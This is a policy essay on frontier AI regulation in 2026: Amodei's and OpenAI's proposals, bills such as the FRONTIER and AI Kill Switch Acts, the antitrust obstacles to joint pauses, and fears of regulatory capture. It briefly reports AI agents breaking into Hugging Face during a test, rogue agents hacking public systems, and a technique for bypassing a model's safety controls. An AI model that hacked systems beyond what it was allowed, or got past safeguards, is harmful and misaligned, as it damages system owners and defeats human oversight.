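Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, stresses dependence on AI. Armies, hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies are all adopting it, he writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, and governments now associate it with survival. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't check, or that Beijing would pause while American firms led. Inspectors can't examine a model the way they can a centrifuge plant. He expects limits to hold only if they benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

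Domestic rivals also gain from a pause. Amodei says Anthropic decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a powerful model, and months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and got the publicity. No law followed Anthropic's decision. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next training run.

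Politicians make the same argument about China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

Amodei partly agrees. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first concerns whether a pause is feasible, and the other two are reasons not to want one.

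If all this is right, a developer will fight any rule that takes its product away, and its customers and government will help. President Trump found the opposite behaviour so strange that he treated it as evidence of a hoax, asking in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

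### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

The regulation that Amodei wants wouldn't bankrupt anybody, at least as he describes it. His essay sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. Regulators could block a release or an internal training run.
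- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do.
- A company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them without matching improvements in safety and security.

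In September Amodei had also suggested a cap on the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs employee who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the testing and threshold principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that a regulator could stop a training run even when no danger is imminent, and he calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

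A few hours after Amodei published, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, released *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, that would mostly mean showing that people can monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

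The statement doesn't name an enforcer or a penalty. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, suggesting a limit on the yearly growth of frontier capability and an international authority that could inspect and audit developers.

But OpenAI gave a commercial reason for wanting common rules. It had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. The German carmakers were in the same position when they had to fit catalytic converters and their competitors didn't. A company in that position wants a rule because it has already taken on the cost, and it doesn't need a replacement product to sell.

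### Do the differences matter for these rules?

The lack of a replacement matters most when a rule removes the product. Most of what Amodei asks for would leave every existing model on sale. Audits and evaluators would add costs, and a waiting period would slow research. A threshold can stop the next model, but the developer can still sell the current one, though its value declines over months. Only an emergency shutdown or a full stop would leave a developer in the position the pessimists describe.

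A law that bound every American developer would also protect the more restrained ones from domestic rivals. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, calls it "pretty convenient" to propose a pause while billions of dollars are coming in and would keep coming. The post treats this as grounds for cynicism, but it is also a reason a leading developer might sincerely support a rule. Anthropic has no other business, so it loses more than Google would when a rival overtakes it and has a stronger interest in a rule that binds both. Its dependence on AI would also make it fight a ban harder.

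The American government has also taken models away from users who depended on them. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company had to switch both models off for customers worldwide, according to The Next Web. Officials were worried about a published technique for bypassing Fable 5's safety controls. Amir draws a different lesson, because Anthropic said that rival systems had the same weakness. Both readings are fair, since a government that sees a security threat can cut off customers at once, but an order against one company does little if its competitors sell much the same thing.

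China is the hardest difference between the CFC and AI cases to dismiss. An American law can't bind Chinese developers, and limits on chip exports are only a rough equivalent of the trade restrictions that kept CFC producers from moving abroad. Amir notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips within a year of tighter American controls. This shows that the controls have gaps, but not that they have failed, since Amodei still estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind.

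The more the newest model speeds up research, the more of that lead a waiting period would use up. Suppose the model makes researchers 20% faster than the previous one does. Without a wait, they would finish in 75 days what takes 90 days with the previous model, so a 90-day wait loses them 15 days. If the new model doubles their speed, the same wait loses them 45 days. With two such models a year, the annual loss is 30 days in the first case and 90 in the second. If Chinese developers otherwise kept pace, a six-month lead would last about six years in the first case and two in the second. These speeds are hypothetical, and the loss would grow as models became better at research, which is when Amodei most wants the wait to apply. A wait of this kind would slow developers much less than a pause, but a regulator who extended it repeatedly could use up the lead.

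The last reason for optimism is that rules might lead companies to develop replacements, as the expectation of limits on CFCs did. A threshold based on whether people can monitor a model would reward the first developer to build a capable model that met it, because that developer could sell its model while competitors waited. This is the weakest part of the optimistic case. Chemical producers had a list of candidate compounds to test in 1986, but nobody has such a list for AI, and the industry hasn't agreed how to measure capability, let alone safety.

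A ban on superintelligence is a special case because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. No hospital or army depends on it, so nobody needs a substitute. The opposition would come from developers and investors who have bought chips expecting to build it.

### What prompted each proposal

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. The bills and the developers' pauses came close together, but the timing is poor evidence that one led to the other, because the same events set off both. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), this and similar incidents prompted more than 1,100 employees of leading developers to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help build a way to slow AI development. Some in the industry saw the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI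 as a direct result of the letter.

| Step | Date | Does it bind competitors? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | 2025 to mid-2026 | Yes, in each state | Neither the summer's incidents nor the training pauses |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft 4 June 2026, bill 23 July | It would | The draft preceded the incidents and the training pauses |
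| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | No, Anthropic only | A reported way round safety controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | It would | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23–24 September 2026 | It would | Incidents, employees' warnings and training pauses |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No, voluntary | The same, and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators |
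| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed 30 November 2026 | It would | Anthropic's own 14-day rule |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or autonomous action. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

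The bill they filed in July kept the licensed verifiers only for the largest developers. The Commerce Department, which would be in charge, could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe was imminent (Fathom, 2026). Amodei's thresholds would do something similar.

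Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, filed the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to be able to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents the Hugging Face breach as the cause. Two days is little time to write a bill, so the sponsors may already have had a draft. The bill might not have applied to the breach, though, because it covers incidents outside structured testing that involve systems a company offers to others, and the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

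Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than anything a developer has requested. It would bar developers from training or modifying any system above a set amount of computing power, and from deploying unreleased ones, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, The Standard reports. Released models could apparently stay on sale, but their makers couldn't update them.

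Much would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria. Current models already do that, so if a court read the criterion broadly and on its own, the ban could reach products that companies depend on today. The argument that AI is different would then fully apply.

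Legislators cite incidents when they explain why they want to regulate AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who want a federal programme to test advanced AI, wrote in September that rogue agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Solender adds that warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI revived several existing bills.

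There is a stronger case that Anthropic's restraint influenced the White House accord. On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not others did, and Altman pledged to match him. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his. But Trump and Johnson were already planning to summon AI leaders to the White House in mid-September because of the public alarm. The accord is also voluntary. In November Amodei went further and asked for mandatory tests and regulators who could block training.

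### States and the November elections

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's similar law already regulate frontier developers, and Illinois has a frontier safety law too. Developers' training pauses can't have caused these laws, because the laws came first. The laws do show that legislators will regulate frontier AI when nobody has a replacement for it, at least if the rules are mild enough to let developers keep selling it.

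Congress has twice tried and failed to override state AI laws while putting little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws, and a later attempt to attach one to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Amodei had opposed the ten-year ban, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of the FRONTIER Act that would set such a minimum, replacing an earlier version that barred states from adding obligations. Her outline came eleven days before Amodei's essay, and fellow Democrats such as Lieu were already demanding the same change.

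The elections that month gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity and water rather than about what models can do. But several new members have radical plans for AI. William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned for a pause on AI development, and Abdul El-Sayed, the state's incoming senator, wants to ban AI that designs its own successors.

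A bill still needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. So although a new Congress makes hearings and votes more likely, the mild FRONTIER Act has a better chance than a moratorium. Amodei's waiting period is too recent for its absence from the main bills to mean much.

### The antitrust obstacle to a joint pause

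Developers could avoid Congress by agreeing among themselves to pause, but American competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output.

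He illustrates the problem with a scheme devised by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. The risk is greater if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and greatest if the companies make a formal pact. The commitments, notification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

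Arguing that an agreement improves safety might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when a society of engineers claimed that competitive bidding led to dangerous buildings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court could be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead proposes a narrower legal protection for cooperation on safety, modelled on existing laws for shared information and joint research.

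The simplest solution is a statute that requires the pause, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The ban on cigarette commercials solved the same problem for cigarette makers. So competition law gives a developer that wants everyone to slow down another reason to ask for a binding rule. It also means the industry can't safely run a joint pause for a year to show legislators that one works. The White House accord avoids the problem because it doesn't limit anyone's output, which is also why it doesn't slow development.

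### Are the leading companies trying to shut out competitors?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks that rules for frontier laboratories would let the companies with the most lawyers write them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether it would override state law. Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. A Fudan University analysis (2026) notes that in June Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause, days after it reportedly filed to go public.

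The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is debating AI openly and distrusts the industry. That lowers the risk of capture more for the broad principles than for the technical details, which Congress would leave to an agency.

Audits would favour incumbents more than a waiting period would. A waiting period is a poor way to shut out rivals because it holds back the developer with the best model the most, while a smaller company below the threshold could use its newest model for research at once. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would raise its costs less than those of a rival without them. By Kennard's reasoning, Anthropic could gain from that.

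To spare small firms, the FRONTIER Act would require only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI to hire licensed verifiers. But *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of verifiers could have the same effect as a ban, because a developer may run out of money while it waits for an assessment. The bill would have a government watchdog check the verification market for such problems every year.

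Amodei has given up two of the usual rewards for supporting regulation. Face wash makers gained a single federal rule in place of differing state ones, and Liggett gained protection from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress, and he says complying with the law shouldn't protect AI companies from liability. Anthropic's leaked draft caused an outcry by leaving the question of state law open, so it isn't clear whether the company's lobbyists will stick to his position when Congress starts writing the law.
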